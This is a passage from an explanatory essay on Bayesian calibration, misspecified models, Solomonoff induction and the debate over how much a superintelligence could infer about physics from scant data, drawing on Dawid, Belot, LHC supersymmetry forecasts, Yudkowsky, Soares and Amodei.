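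Failure would also be hard to interpret. Much less text survives from before 1911 than is used to train a modern model, so a model trained on it would probably reason worse than GPT-6 Astra. Its failure might come from weak reasoning in general rather than from particular difficulty with new hypotheses. ARIA's invented worlds avoid this problem because a model with full modern training can explore them, but their rules may be much easier to find than Einstein's equations.

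### How sure the models are

None of these attempts to find laws tested calibration. Vafa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues compared a network's predictions or internal quantities with the true ones. ARIA counted the correct rules in a submitted theory and took nothing off for wrong ones. A system that submitted three true rules and nine false ones would score the same as one that submitted only the three true ones, even though three quarters of its rules were false.

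Balani and Panda report that accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal reasoning tasks got harder, while the entropy of the output hardly changed. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, and a calibrated system would have spread it more widely as it began to fail. This suggests overconfidence, but the tasks were not about scientific hypotheses, and a model's uncertainty about its next word isn't the same as its uncertainty about a law.

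ARIA could measure calibration by making Albert give a probability for every rule it submits. Suppose each rule stated at 90% scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, if it is true, and log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits, if it is false. A system whose 90% claims were true 90% of the time would gain about 0.53 bits per rule. If only 60% of them were true, it would lose 0.42 bits per rule, and would have done better to say 50% every time. Twenty-five independent claims at 90% would be enough to expose serious overconfidence, because the share that were true would have a standard error of only 6 percentage points.

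## When a calibrated Bayesian is still misled

If Albert had to give a probability for each rule it submitted, its score would show whether it was overconfident, but not whether it had considered the true rules. A reasoner can begin with modest probabilities, apply Bayes' rule correctly and still become almost certain of something false. The only failure that tentative belief completely prevents is starting from a probability that no evidence can change.

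### Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1

Kant's treatment of geometry is an example of such a starting point. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that space is the form in which the human mind arranges whatever it perceives, so Euclid's geometry must hold for every object anyone could observe. He wrote that the idea of two straight lines enclosing a figure contains no contradiction, although nobody could ever experience such a figure. In Bayesian terms, he gave Euclidean space a probability of 1 and every other kind of space a probability of 0, even though he granted that the others were logically possible.

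General relativity made the question testable. When the sun bends starlight, half of the bending comes from the curvature of space, so Einstein's 1913 theory, which treated space as flat, predicted only half the full amount. Spacecraft measurements of the sun's effect on radio signals now agree with general relativity to better than one part in ten thousand.

Suppose one astronomer is certain of Euclidean geometry and another is 99.9% sure of it, or 999 to 1. Ten bits of evidence against it divide the second astronomer's odds by 1,024.

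| Evidence against Euclid | Prior of 0.999 | Prior of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 bits | 49% | 100% |
| 20 bits | 0.1% | 100% |

Each tenfold drop in a hypothesis's prior probability takes about 3.3 more bits of evidence to overcome. Even a prior of one in a billion, like the one imagined for Huygens on universal attraction, is only 30 bits from even odds.

The certain astronomer has to explain the measurements some other way. Henri Poincaré argued in 1902 that physicists could always keep Euclidean geometry by changing their laws of optics or mechanics instead. By positing forces that bend light and shrink rulers by the right amounts, this astronomer could predict every observation correctly. Some of Kant's defenders say that Kant was describing the space of human perception, not of physics. If so, the measurements don't refute him, but his argument no longer has any implications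 for the paths of light.

Cromwell's rule is the advice never to assign a probability of 0 to anything possible. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who pleaded with the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Nobody can follow the rule everywhere. For example, a dart that lands on a board has to hit some point, but the probability that it hits any exactly specified point is 0.

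### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Bayesians must also give a probability of 0 to what seems a real possibility, that they will remain badly calibrated for ever. Dawid proved this in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) for a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain each day and sees the outcome the next. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability. Someone tests him on a selection of days, using any rule that decides whether to include each day before its weather is known. The forecaster must be certain that, if the test goes on for ever, his average forecast on the selected days will match the proportion of those days that are rainy.

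Suppose that each evening a Bayesian forecaster names a temperature that he thinks tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. After 100 days, the maximum has exceeded his figure 80 times. By his own probabilities, the chance of this happening at least 80 times was about one in 1.8 billion. An onlooker would conclude that he guesses too low, but he can't coherently conclude this himself, because each forecast already took account of everything he knew, including his earlier misses. If he names a new figure for tomorrow, he must again think the maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding it.

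A Bayesian's certainty doesn't make him a good forecaster. In a published comment on Dawid's theorem, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagined someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. That person is coherent but will soon be wrong. Dawid shows that, under mild conditions, the forecaster's confidence is justified if his model includes the true probabilities and his prior doesn't exclude them.

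A forecaster can also be calibrated with a false model. Dawid's example is someone who treats each day's weather as independent of the day before. If each day actually repeats the previous day's weather 80% of the time, and it rains on half of all days, he soon learns to forecast about a 50% chance of rain every day, which matches the average. But it rains on 80% of the days that follow rain. Like Anna with her ten systems of physics, he is calibrated but has missed the pattern that would have made his forecasts useful.

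In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) used results of this kind to object to Bayesian accounts of rationality. A related theorem implies that Bayesians must be certain that unlimited data would lead them to the truth about any hypothesis concerning those data. Belot considers an open-minded reasoner, one whose opinion could always be reversed by some further run of data. Some infinite data streams would reverse it again and again, so it would never settle. In one mathematical sense, almost all streams are like this, yet the reasoner must give the whole set of them probability 0. Belot complains that the theorems make "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

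Adam Elga's reply, *Bayesian humility*, rejects countable additivity, an assumption behind the theorems. This assumption requires the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is true to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. A fair lottery over all the whole numbers would break this rule, since each ticket would have a probability of 0 but one would have to win. Bayesians who allow such lotteries can doubt that they will reach the truth. Gong and colleagues object that the beliefs Elga proposes are not modest, because they can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

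*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) criticizes Belot's sense of "almost all". By that standard, almost all streams of coin tosses have a proportion of heads that never settles down. Anyone who based their beliefs on the standard would have to be nearly sure, before tossing a coin, that no coin has a long-run frequency of heads, which is an extreme opinion. A collection of streams can therefore be large in Belot's sense and still very improbable.

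The dispute is about infinite streams, and Kadane noted that no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinite future. Dawid's practical advice matters more to a scientist. He would treat his own probabilities like the output of a computer forecasting system, and modify or replace them when their record is bad. Bayes' rule doesn't include this step, and Dawid admitted that the replacement might not do better.

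### When every hypothesis is false

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A gambler considers only two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it lands heads 90% of the time, and gives each a probability of 50%. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the evidence favours the fair coin by 42 bits, or about four trillion to one, so the gambler is practically certain that the coin is fair, even though it isn't.

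More tosses make this worse. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the result is more than six standard errors from what a fair coin should give, so anyone testing only the fair-coin hypothesis would seriously doubt it. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list, and the other one fits the data far worse.

*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates around the hypotheses closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of bits per observation by which a false hypothesis predicts worse than the true one. For the gambler's coin, the divergence is 0.03 bits for the fair hypothesis and 0.45 bits for the other. The difference of 0.42 bits per toss gives the 42 bits after 100 tosses.

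*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that the posterior need not settle when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the coin is fair and the gambler considers only two hypotheses, 40% heads and 60% heads. Each head multiplies the odds on 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, which is enough to make the gambler almost certain of one hypothesis. Later tosses will eventually make him just as certain of the other.

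According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), more data usually weaken the influence of a bad prior but generally can't correct a bad model. The stated margins of error are also unreliable when the model is wrong, because they are calculated on the assumption that it is right.

The posterior can even move away from the best hypothesis available. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data in which half the points scatter around a flat line and the other half all sit at a single point on it. The reasoner can choose the flat line or more complicated curves, but wrongly assumes that the scatter is the same everywhere. With 100 points, standard Bayesian inference produced curves that were too wiggly and predicted badly. In related experiments, the posterior shifted toward more and more complicated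 models as the data grew.

The exact points cause the error. If many curves nearly agree at one place and differ elsewhere, a blend of them imitates scatter that vanishes at that place. The blend therefore describes the spread of the data better than the flat line does, although each curve alone is worse than the line. Grünwald and van Ommen correct for this by discounting the evidence. In the example with 100 points, their method multiplied the logarithm of each likelihood by about 0.4, so ten bits of evidence counted as four, and the predictions became very good. They leave open how often real data behave like this.

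A reasoner can also reserve some probability for "something else". This works well for coins, because someone can spell out what "something else" predicts. Suppose the gambler adds the hypothesis that the coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, this hypothesis fits the result about as well as the fair-coin hypothesis does. After 600 in 1,000, the evidence favours it over a fair coin by about 20 million to one. Physicists can't do the same for theories that nobody has thought of. A physicist in 1900 could not have calculated how probable Mercury's orbit was under all the unknown theories of gravity. Reserving 30% for those theories would have made the physicist's confidence in Newton more reasonable, but it would not have predicted anything.

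The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that this predicament is common. Scientists often accept a theory because it is the best they can think of, and in the past they have repeatedly missed serious alternatives that their evidence supported equally well. One of his examples is Charles Darwin, who supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. Stanford thinks Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material.

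Some critics reply that many more people now look for alternatives, and that past failures in 19th-century biology may be weak evidence about physics today. This is a fair objection to any fixed estimate of how often scientists miss something, but it doesn't help a reasoner who has missed the truth, as every reader of Descartes had in 1644.

### Supersymmetry before the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists made careful Bayesian forecasts of what the Large Hadron Collider would find. In supersymmetry, every known type of particle has a partner, and the partners must be heavy or experimenters would already have seen them. *Natural Priors, CMSSM Fits and LHC Weather Forecasts* (Allanach, Cranmer and colleagues, 2007) uses a simple version of the theory. Two of its main parameters are starting masses, one shared by the partners of matter particles and the other by the partners of force-carrying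 particles.

They combined this model with indirect evidence, including the amount of dark matter in the universe and the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Earlier fits had used a prior that was flat in one of the model's derived quantities, under which the starting masses could plausibly be as high as 4,000 GeV for the partners of matter and 1,500 GeV for the partners of force carriers. (A proton's mass is about 1 GeV.) Allanach and colleagues thought it more natural for the fundamental masses to be of similar size. Before they used the indirect evidence, their new prior favoured starting masses below 500 GeV for the partners of matter and around 180 GeV for the partners of force carriers. The final fit also favoured light partners.

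They gave a 95% probability that partners that feel the strong nuclear force would be produced at a rate of at least 360 femtobarns, or at least 3,600 pairs in a year at the collider's low initial intensity. They also gave a 93% probability, or 85% with a looser version of the prior, that the masses would fall in an order that let physicists measure several partners through one chain of decays.

The collider has found no such partners. By the end of 2018 its two largest experiments had each collected about 14 times as much data as in the forecast's first year, enough for some 50,000 pairs at the forecast's lower limit. The actual collisions had slightly less energy, which would make the number somewhat smaller. Even if each experiment could recognise only 2% of the pairs, it would have found about a thousand. Under simple assumptions about how the particles decay, searches have excluded gluinos,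 the partners of the particles that bind quarks, up to about 2,300 GeV. In this model that corresponds to a starting mass of about 1,000 GeV for the partners of force carriers, so part of the older prior's range remains possible.

Some of the evidence was also misleading. The muon's measured magnetism exceeded the standard prediction by 3.6 standard errors, an excess that light partners could explain. Allanach and colleagues noted that a different set of data gave a significantly different prediction. In 2025 an international group of theorists revised the standard prediction, and the discrepancy disappeared. An auxiliary assumption had been wrong, as one might have been in the case of Descartes's colliding balls.

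Allanach and colleagues said repeatedly that their probabilities assumed the model was correct, and warned that the data were too scarce to override the choice of prior. A reader who forgot that the model was assumed to be correct would have been 95% sure of a discovery that never came. Someone who gave the model a 20% chance should have given production at or above the forecast rate only a 19% chance. If the collider would certainly have revealed partners at that rate, their absence lowers the model's probability from 20% to about 1%. The forecast was useful to this second reader because it made the failed search strong evidence against the model.

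Comparing different priors can't remove the condition that the model is true. Cabrera (2010) reported in *Bayesian Study and Naturalness in MSSM Forecast for the LHC* that results for the same model hardly changed from one prior to another. This stability shows that the data outweigh the choice of prior within the model, but all of those priors give a probability of 0 to everything outside it.

### Including every computable hypothesis

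Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply to the problem of missing hypotheses that their ideal predictor includes every computable hypothesis. If the world is computable, the true hypothesis is included from the start.

If a program of K binary digits generates the data without any randomness, the predictor will give a probability below 50% to at most K of the digits that actually occur, however long the data continue. The program's starting weight is about 2⁻ᴷ, and it gives the actual data a probability of 1, so the blend of all programs gives any stretch of the data a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ. That probability is the product of the predictor's probabilities for each digit in turn. Each digit given a probability below 50% cuts the product by more than half, so more than K such digits would bring it below 2⁻ᴷ.

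*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Rathmanner and Hutter, puts the bound in terms of total error. If the error on each digit is the probability given to the wrong value, the errors add up to no more than

K × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 K

The bound is about 347 over an endless stream if the laws of physics take 500 digits, which is Yudkowsky's placeholder. If the data involve chance, a similar bound holds for the expected squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities.

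But K must also cover the bridge rules that connect the laws to the pixels. If those take a megabyte, as one commenter on the falling apple guessed, K is larger than the number of digits in a webcam frame, and the predictor could get every digit of the first frame wrong without violating the bound. The bound guarantees good predictions eventually, but that is little help when the predictor has only three frames.

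The bound also covers predictions, not laws. If two programs produce the same digits, their relative weights never change, even if one contains Newton's forces and the other contains something quite different. In practice, a neural network has predicted planetary orbits without finding Newton's law.

A theory's starting weight also depends on the choice of programming language. For any theory, someone can design a language in which a one-digit instruction stands for it, giving the theory a starting weight of about one half. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of digits, but that number has no upper limit. If a translator takes 1,000 digits, a theory's starting weight can differ between the two languages by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Defenders reply that the predictions will converge with enough data.

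No computer can carry out the method, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why no computable substitute can keep its guarantee. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a simple program can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and outputting whichever digit has the lower predicted probability. The predictor never gives the correct digit more than a 50% chance, so every real machine has some computable pattern that it will never learn.

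Sterkenburg also reports that defenders can't combine their answers to the problems of language and computability. They answer the first by pointing out that ideal predictors converge in the long run, and the second by proposing approximations, but two approximations need not converge with each other.

A close approximation to ideal Solomonoff induction can also make large errors. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be extremely close to the ideal on average and still make a total error that grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment, while the ideal's error grows only in proportion to it. The proof alters the predictor's answers only after histories to which the ideal assigns very low probability. In a world where one of those histories is certain to occur, the predictor gives the altered answers. This is a worst case, and an approximation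 could do well in the actual world. Whether it does depends on which patterns it favours, so its designers have to make assumptions about the world, as other scientists do.

### Confidence because nobody has found an alternative

Physicists sometimes trust a theory partly because long searches have produced no rival. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger defend this as legitimate Bayesian reasoning. They apply it mainly to string theory, which tries to unify gravity with the other forces and has no direct experimental support. (Richard Dawid, a philosopher of physics, is not the Philip Dawid who proved the calibration theorem.)

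Their argument depends on how many rival theories are possible. If few theories fit the known facts, a search for rivals is more likely to find none, and the one theory that scientists have is more likely to be true. Failure to find a rival is therefore evidence that few exist, which raises the probability of the theory even though nobody has tested its predictions.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a theory has no rivals and must be true, and a 90% chance that it has nine equally good rivals, in which case it has a 10% chance of being true. Its overall probability is therefore 19% at the start. Scientists then search for rivals and find none.

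| Chance of missing all nine rivals if they exist | Probability of the theory after the search |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 90% | 20% |

The reasoning is valid, but the result depends almost entirely on how good the search was. Einstein had found nearly the right equations for gravity by 1913, but he rejected them by mistake. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger acknowledge that scientists may fail to find alternatives because the problem is hard. They suggest looking at how often similar theories in the same field have succeeded. The Higgs boson is a good example for them, since physicists had come to expect it long before the Large Hadron Collider found it in 2012. But many theorists also thought supersymmetry was much the best explanation of why the Higgs boson is so light, and they expected the collider to find the partner particles it predicts. None have been found.

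The physicist Carlo Rovelli objects to the word "confirmation". For a Bayesian, evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all, even from 19% to 20%, but most people take a confirmed theory to be well established. The premise that string theory has no competitors is also doubtful, because Rovelli himself works on a rival approach to quantum gravity. And for someone already certain that the number of possible rivals is infinite, the argument gives the theory no support, because a failed search for rivals can't change that belief.

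## What critics and proponents disagree about

The words "deduce", "derive" and "figure out", like "confirmation", can describe claims of very different strength, which confuses the argument about AI. Someone who says a superintelligence could work out general relativity from a falling apple might be making any of five claims.

| Claim | What it would mean for relativity and the apple |
|---|---|
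| Certainty | No other theory could be true |
| Generation | The machine thinks of Einstein's equations as a candidate |
| Evidence | The video makes those equations more probable than their rivals |
| Search | The machine can find them with an affordable amount of computing |
| Precision | The machine can predict well enough to build something that works |

People can achieve one of these without the others. Einstein had nearly the right equations in his notebook before he published the wrong ones in 1913, so he had generated the theory without recognising it. Engineers still build good bridges with Newton's mechanics, which is precise enough for that even though relativity has replaced it as a fundamental theory.

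### Certainty

In *Infinite Certainty* (2008), Yudkowsky declines to assign a probability of 1 to any statement, even 2 + 2 = 4. He argues that anyone who is 99.99% sure of something should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with the same confidence and get about one wrong, and he doubts that people could do this with statements like "53 is a prime number". At 99.9999% confidence, they would have to make a million statements with about one mistake, which would take nearly a year at one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day.

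In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky also argues that no finite amount of evidence can produce certainty, because the logarithm of the odds, which can be measured in bits, would have to be infinite.

A theoretical physicist writing in Science 2.0 in November 2026 objected to headlines about AI "solving" quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile relativity with quantum mechanics. The physicist argued that physicists can only test a theory, not prove it as mathematicians prove a theorem. That is a fair reply to the headlines, though Yudkowsky would agree that no theory becomes certain. The physicist also granted that an AI might write down a better candidate than string theory or its rivals. The remaining objection is that no experiment yet favours one candidate over the others.

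Other critics appeal to David Hume, the 18th-century Scottish philosopher who argued that people learn what causes what only from experience. His argument counts against Eddington's imaginary intelligence, which was supposed to work out the properties of radium without observing our universe, but a machine with a webcam has some experience, however little. Critics who cite Hume mostly want forecasters to be less sure about the dangers of AI, and a forecaster could become less sure without rejecting any hypothesis.

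### Thinking of the right theory

Brett Hall, a podcaster who follows the physicist David Deutsch, disputes an earlier step in the argument. Deutsch agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper that people create explanations by guessing and then criticise their guesses, and that no method leads from data to an explanation. In a talk about AI forecasts, Hall (2025) argues that both pessimists and optimists wrongly assume that some version of Bayesian reasoning will create new knowledge.

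Hall is right that Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses that someone has already supplied, but this doesn't count against the modest claim about the apple. If theories are guesses, a machine could guess relativity after one frame, or before it had seen any. In the passage that titotal attacks, Yudkowsky first recalls that Riemann invented his geometries before Einstein had a use for them. Riemann did so without measurements of gravity, which is the sort of creation Deutsch has in mind.

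Some of Deutsch's followers add that current AI systems can only recombine what people have written, but GPT-5.5 has since worked out the rules of an invented chemistry. They also cite Popper's argument that nobody can predict future discoveries, because predicting one would mean having already made it. This rules out describing an unknown theory in advance, but people can still forecast that someone will find one, and they had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test for AI before anybody had a proof.

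One participant in the LessWrong discussion *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* made a more careful case for an AI's ability to generate hypotheses. The participant cited Adam, a robot that ran its own biology experiments, and a Cornell University program that had recovered laws of motion from measurements of moving objects such as pendulums. Neither machine could infer relativity from a blade of grass, but their success was supposed to make it more likely that a superintelligence could think of relativity and notice that it was consistent with the apple's motion. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but a constant downward force is also consistent with the apple's motion, so consistency is a low standard.

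### Evidence that picks it out

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argued that nobody could learn how the human body works just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature. He also thought that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), writing that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality, and that running an algorithm faster is no substitute.

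Particle physics mostly supports Kelly's view that experimental evidence is necessary. Theorists expected both the Higgs boson and supersymmetric partners, and only a collider could show which of these particles would appear.

Medicine is a less clear case, because some answers were already in published research before anyone noticed them. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson noticed that fish oil changes the blood in ways that should help, and a clinical trial published three years later found that it did help some patients. Swanson got the hypothesis and some of the evidence from reading, but doctors needed the trial to learn whether the treatment worked.

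Some LessWrong writers do make the strong claim that titotal attacks, that a few minutes of ordinary video would be enough to derive Newton's physics, and probably relativity and quantum theory as well. One of their arguments is that any picture of the night sky shows gravity bending light.

The sun bends starlight from every direction, but the shift is only about four thousandths of an arcsecond for a star at right angles to the sun, and smaller for stars on the night side of the sky. If a webcam spreads a 60-degree view over 640 pixels, each pixel covers about 340 arcseconds, some 80,000 times the shift at right angles. The Hipparcos satellite measured the bending far from the sun in the 1990s, but its designers had built it to locate stars to about a thousandth of an arcsecond. Ordinary video would not have given even a cleverer viewer data of comparable precision.

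### The cost of searching

A reasoner needs less evidence to identify a short theory, but the theory can still be very hard to find, and an exhaustive search may be impossible. Yudkowsky uses 500 binary digits as a placeholder for the length of the laws of physics, and there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ strings of that length. A computer that had checked a billion billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10³⁵, enough to cover every string of 118 digits.

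A real machine therefore needs hints about where to look, as Einstein had in the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate. Even with good hints, the search can be long. GPT-6 Astra guessed the right kinds of terms for its unknown curve but still didn't find the numbers.

### Building something that works

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares grant that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip would still take 72 minutes, only 2.5 times as fast as before.

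They then list ways an AI could manage with fewer or quicker tests. It could run many tests in parallel, or find that old observations already contain the answer. Their boldest suggestion is to take the ten best guesses about how the world works and build a device that would work whichever is true.

A design that works under several candidate systems of physics would greatly help a calibrated reasoner with little evidence. If one design worked under all ten of Anna's systems, she would build a working instrument every time instead of one time in ten. But this requires that such a design exist and that the true system be among the ten. Suppose a device depends on six independent unknowns, and the ten best guesses about each have a 90% chance of including the truth. The chance that they include the truth about all six is 53%, and the device would have to work under a million combinations of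 guesses.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the Global Positioning System as an example. Clocks on its satellites run faster than clocks on the ground, and relativity predicts a difference of about 38 microseconds a day. They report that the satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. But on NTS-2, a test satellite launched in 1977, engineers had fitted a correction that controllers could switch on. This prepared them for both possibilities, and they still ran a test to choose between them. The controllers let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days, found that its rate was within 1% of Einstein's prediction, and then switched the correction on.

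The right theory wasn't precise enough by itself, either. The measured rate differed from the prediction by about 4 parts in a trillion, which was within the accuracy of the clock. That difference adds up to a third of a microsecond a day, enough time for light to travel about 100 metres. GPS operators therefore keep measuring each clock and sending it corrections.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* applies this kind of objection to molecular machines. It argues that an experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already studied every part on it. Nobody has studied the parts of a new molecular machine so thoroughly. One reply is that an AI could simulate everything, since physicists know the relevant laws. But an exact description of 300 interacting quantum particles, each with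 only two possible states, can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An AI would have to rely on approximations or on designs that tolerate errors. Both often work, but it is hard to know how well they would work for a new kind of machine without the experiment of building one.

Space missions show how much careful thought can achieve without a full test. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers who can't afford many launches put great effort into getting each probe right. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats space missions as a warning, because engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until the craft arrives. The Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, and investigators thought its software had probably registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines. The laws of motion were not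 in doubt, and knowing the laws of physics perfectly would not have revealed the mistake, though a smarter designer might have caught it.

### How the words shift

Critics sometimes attack a stronger claim than the one that was made. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* refers to deduction in its title, but the passage it examines describes a hypothesis that the machine considers.

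Proponents helped cause this confusion. LessWrong's rerun of *That Alien Message* includes a summary from the site's wiki, which states that a huge team of cryptographers and physicists could "deduce principles on the order of Galilean gravity" from one or two frames. The summary uses the stronger word, "deduce", and allows less data than the story did, even though two frames can't show that anything is accelerating.

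Proponents also defend the weak claim and then rely on a stronger one. A commenter at Understanding AI first argued that a superintelligence would consider relativity among its hypotheses, then in the same comment invited doubters to estimate how much evidence it takes to "derive" relativity, which is a different question. Yudkowsky's story has a similar gap. Its moral is that a machine would consider a theory, but in its plot the humans act on what they know. By then they have internet access and don't depend on a few pictures, so the plot no longer illustrates the moral.

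In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as proof that smart people can "deduce" a great deal from very limited observations, and conclude that the need for experiments will constrain AI much less than people expect. Einstein's case supports the claim that a reasoner can find a law with few new observations, but it offers little evidence that a reasoner can predict how an unfamiliar molecule will behave, which a builder of molecular machines would need to do.

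Acting on a theory can require much more evidence than considering it. A machine that gives relativity one chance in a thousand needs about 14 bits of evidence to become 95% sure of it, and three frames of an apple supply none that favours it over Newton's theory. How sure the machine must be before acting depends on what it could gain or lose. If it would lose nothing by failing, a 5% chance of success may be worth taking. If it would lose nine times what it would gain by succeeding, it needs a chance above 90%.

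### How far existing data can go

Even when the two sides agree on definitions, they disagree about how well existing data distinguish between theories. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, took a middle position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He rejected both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that a shortage of data would leave it with little to contribute. He thought AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. But he doubted that superintelligence would help particle physicists much until they had a bigger accelerator, because they have many theories and too little data to choose between them.

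Quantum gravity fits his description well. The Large Hadron Collider reaches about one part in 10¹⁵ of the energy at which physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become strong. Two theories that differ only near that energy predict practically the same results for every collision so far, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good example on the other side. Mercury's orbit already supported relativity before the eclipse of 1919, and they call it a "crutch" to insist that only new observations count, useful mainly to a civilization prone to hindsight bias and cheating. (They say the theory waited eight years for a test on new data. That is true only if one starts from 1911, when Einstein published a prediction half the right size. The finished theory waited three and a half.)

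The physicist at Science 2.0 gives more weight to predictions made in advance, especially for AI. If a model's theory matches a known result, that result may have been in its training data, or the developers may have tried many theories and published the one that matched. Yudkowsky and Soares are right in principle, because Bayes' rule does not depend on when an observation was made. But a match is weak evidence if the makers of a false theory could have fitted it to the known answer almost as easily, as Descartes could with his particles. If the theory comes from an AI that has read nearly all of physics, a public prediction made beforehand would be much easier to trust than a match with a known result.

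### How much to trust priors

When existing data favour neither of two theories, a reasoner has to rely on priors. Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), defends this with a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. A salesman points out that everyone who has withdrawn money got back 144% of it after two years. He says that predicting the same return for new investors is empirical, and dismisses anything else as theory. Another character, the Epistemologist, answers that nobody has observed the step from past payments to future ones, so the salesman relies on a theory too. Hume made much the same point about all predictions.

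An honest fund and a fraud would both have made those early payments, so the Epistemologist can't distinguish them from the payments alone and draws on wider knowledge of how people and investments behave. That reasoning is sound, but it weakens the case for the apple, because a machine that has seen only three frames has no wider knowledge. Yudkowsky's Epistemologist also says that counting the bytes of a computer program won't settle whether to trust the fund, and that simplicity alone settles few cases. Proponents of the strong claim need fundamental physics to be one of those cases. It could be, but their main evidence so far is the simplicity of the laws that people have already found.

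The dialogue also contains a reply to Popper's followers, who hold that experiments can refute a theory but never make it probable. If someone picks up a coin and declares that it always lands heads, the theory is easy to test, because each toss has an even chance of refuting it if the coin is fair. But being easy to test is no reason to believe it. A Popperian could agree, and wait to see whether the theory survives some tosses. Popperians and Bayesians differ more when someone has to act before any test has distinguished between the competing theories, because a Bayesian can then weigh the risks by their probabilities.

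*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* objects to the idea of a "zero-knowledge" intelligence that infers everything from almost no data. On this view, a mind has to build on what it has already learned, so it can't learn quickly until it knows quite a lot. This is a strong objection to a machine that sees only three frames of video, but a much weaker one to an AI trained on several centuries of scientists' work, because its priors come from their experiments.

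### When new experiments are unavoidable

In a 2026 discussion of Amodei's views, a LessWrong commenter asked why anyone would need an experiment, in principle, if the best known laws of physics fit on a postcard. The commenter argued that experiments establish the laws and after that mainly save computation. Others replied that the laws describe how things change but not what exists to begin with, so someone who knew only the laws would still have to find out what a dog is.

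A postcard with 500 characters holds roughly 3,000 binary digits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two binary digits, so it holds about two million times as much. Many of those letters record accidents of evolution that no law of physics implies, and biologists had to read them from actual cells. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the Human Genome Project for a different reason. The project finished two years early because researchers kept improving their slowest steps. An AI might speed up experiments in the same way, but it would still need observations.

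Once people have collected enough facts of this kind, a machine may need few new ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. It can accurately predict the shapes of many other proteins without an experiment for each.

A reasoner needs a new experiment if the existing data fit two theories equally well, its priors don't favour either, and every available plan that works under one theory fails under the other. Two theories of quantum gravity may meet the first two conditions, but a bridge builder can ignore the difference because the same design works whichever theory is true. Questions about a new drug often meet all three. Kelly thinks the most important problems, such as ageing, are like the drug case. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find a way round most of them, and Amodei expects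 the need for new experiments to vary by field and to change as AI builds better instruments.

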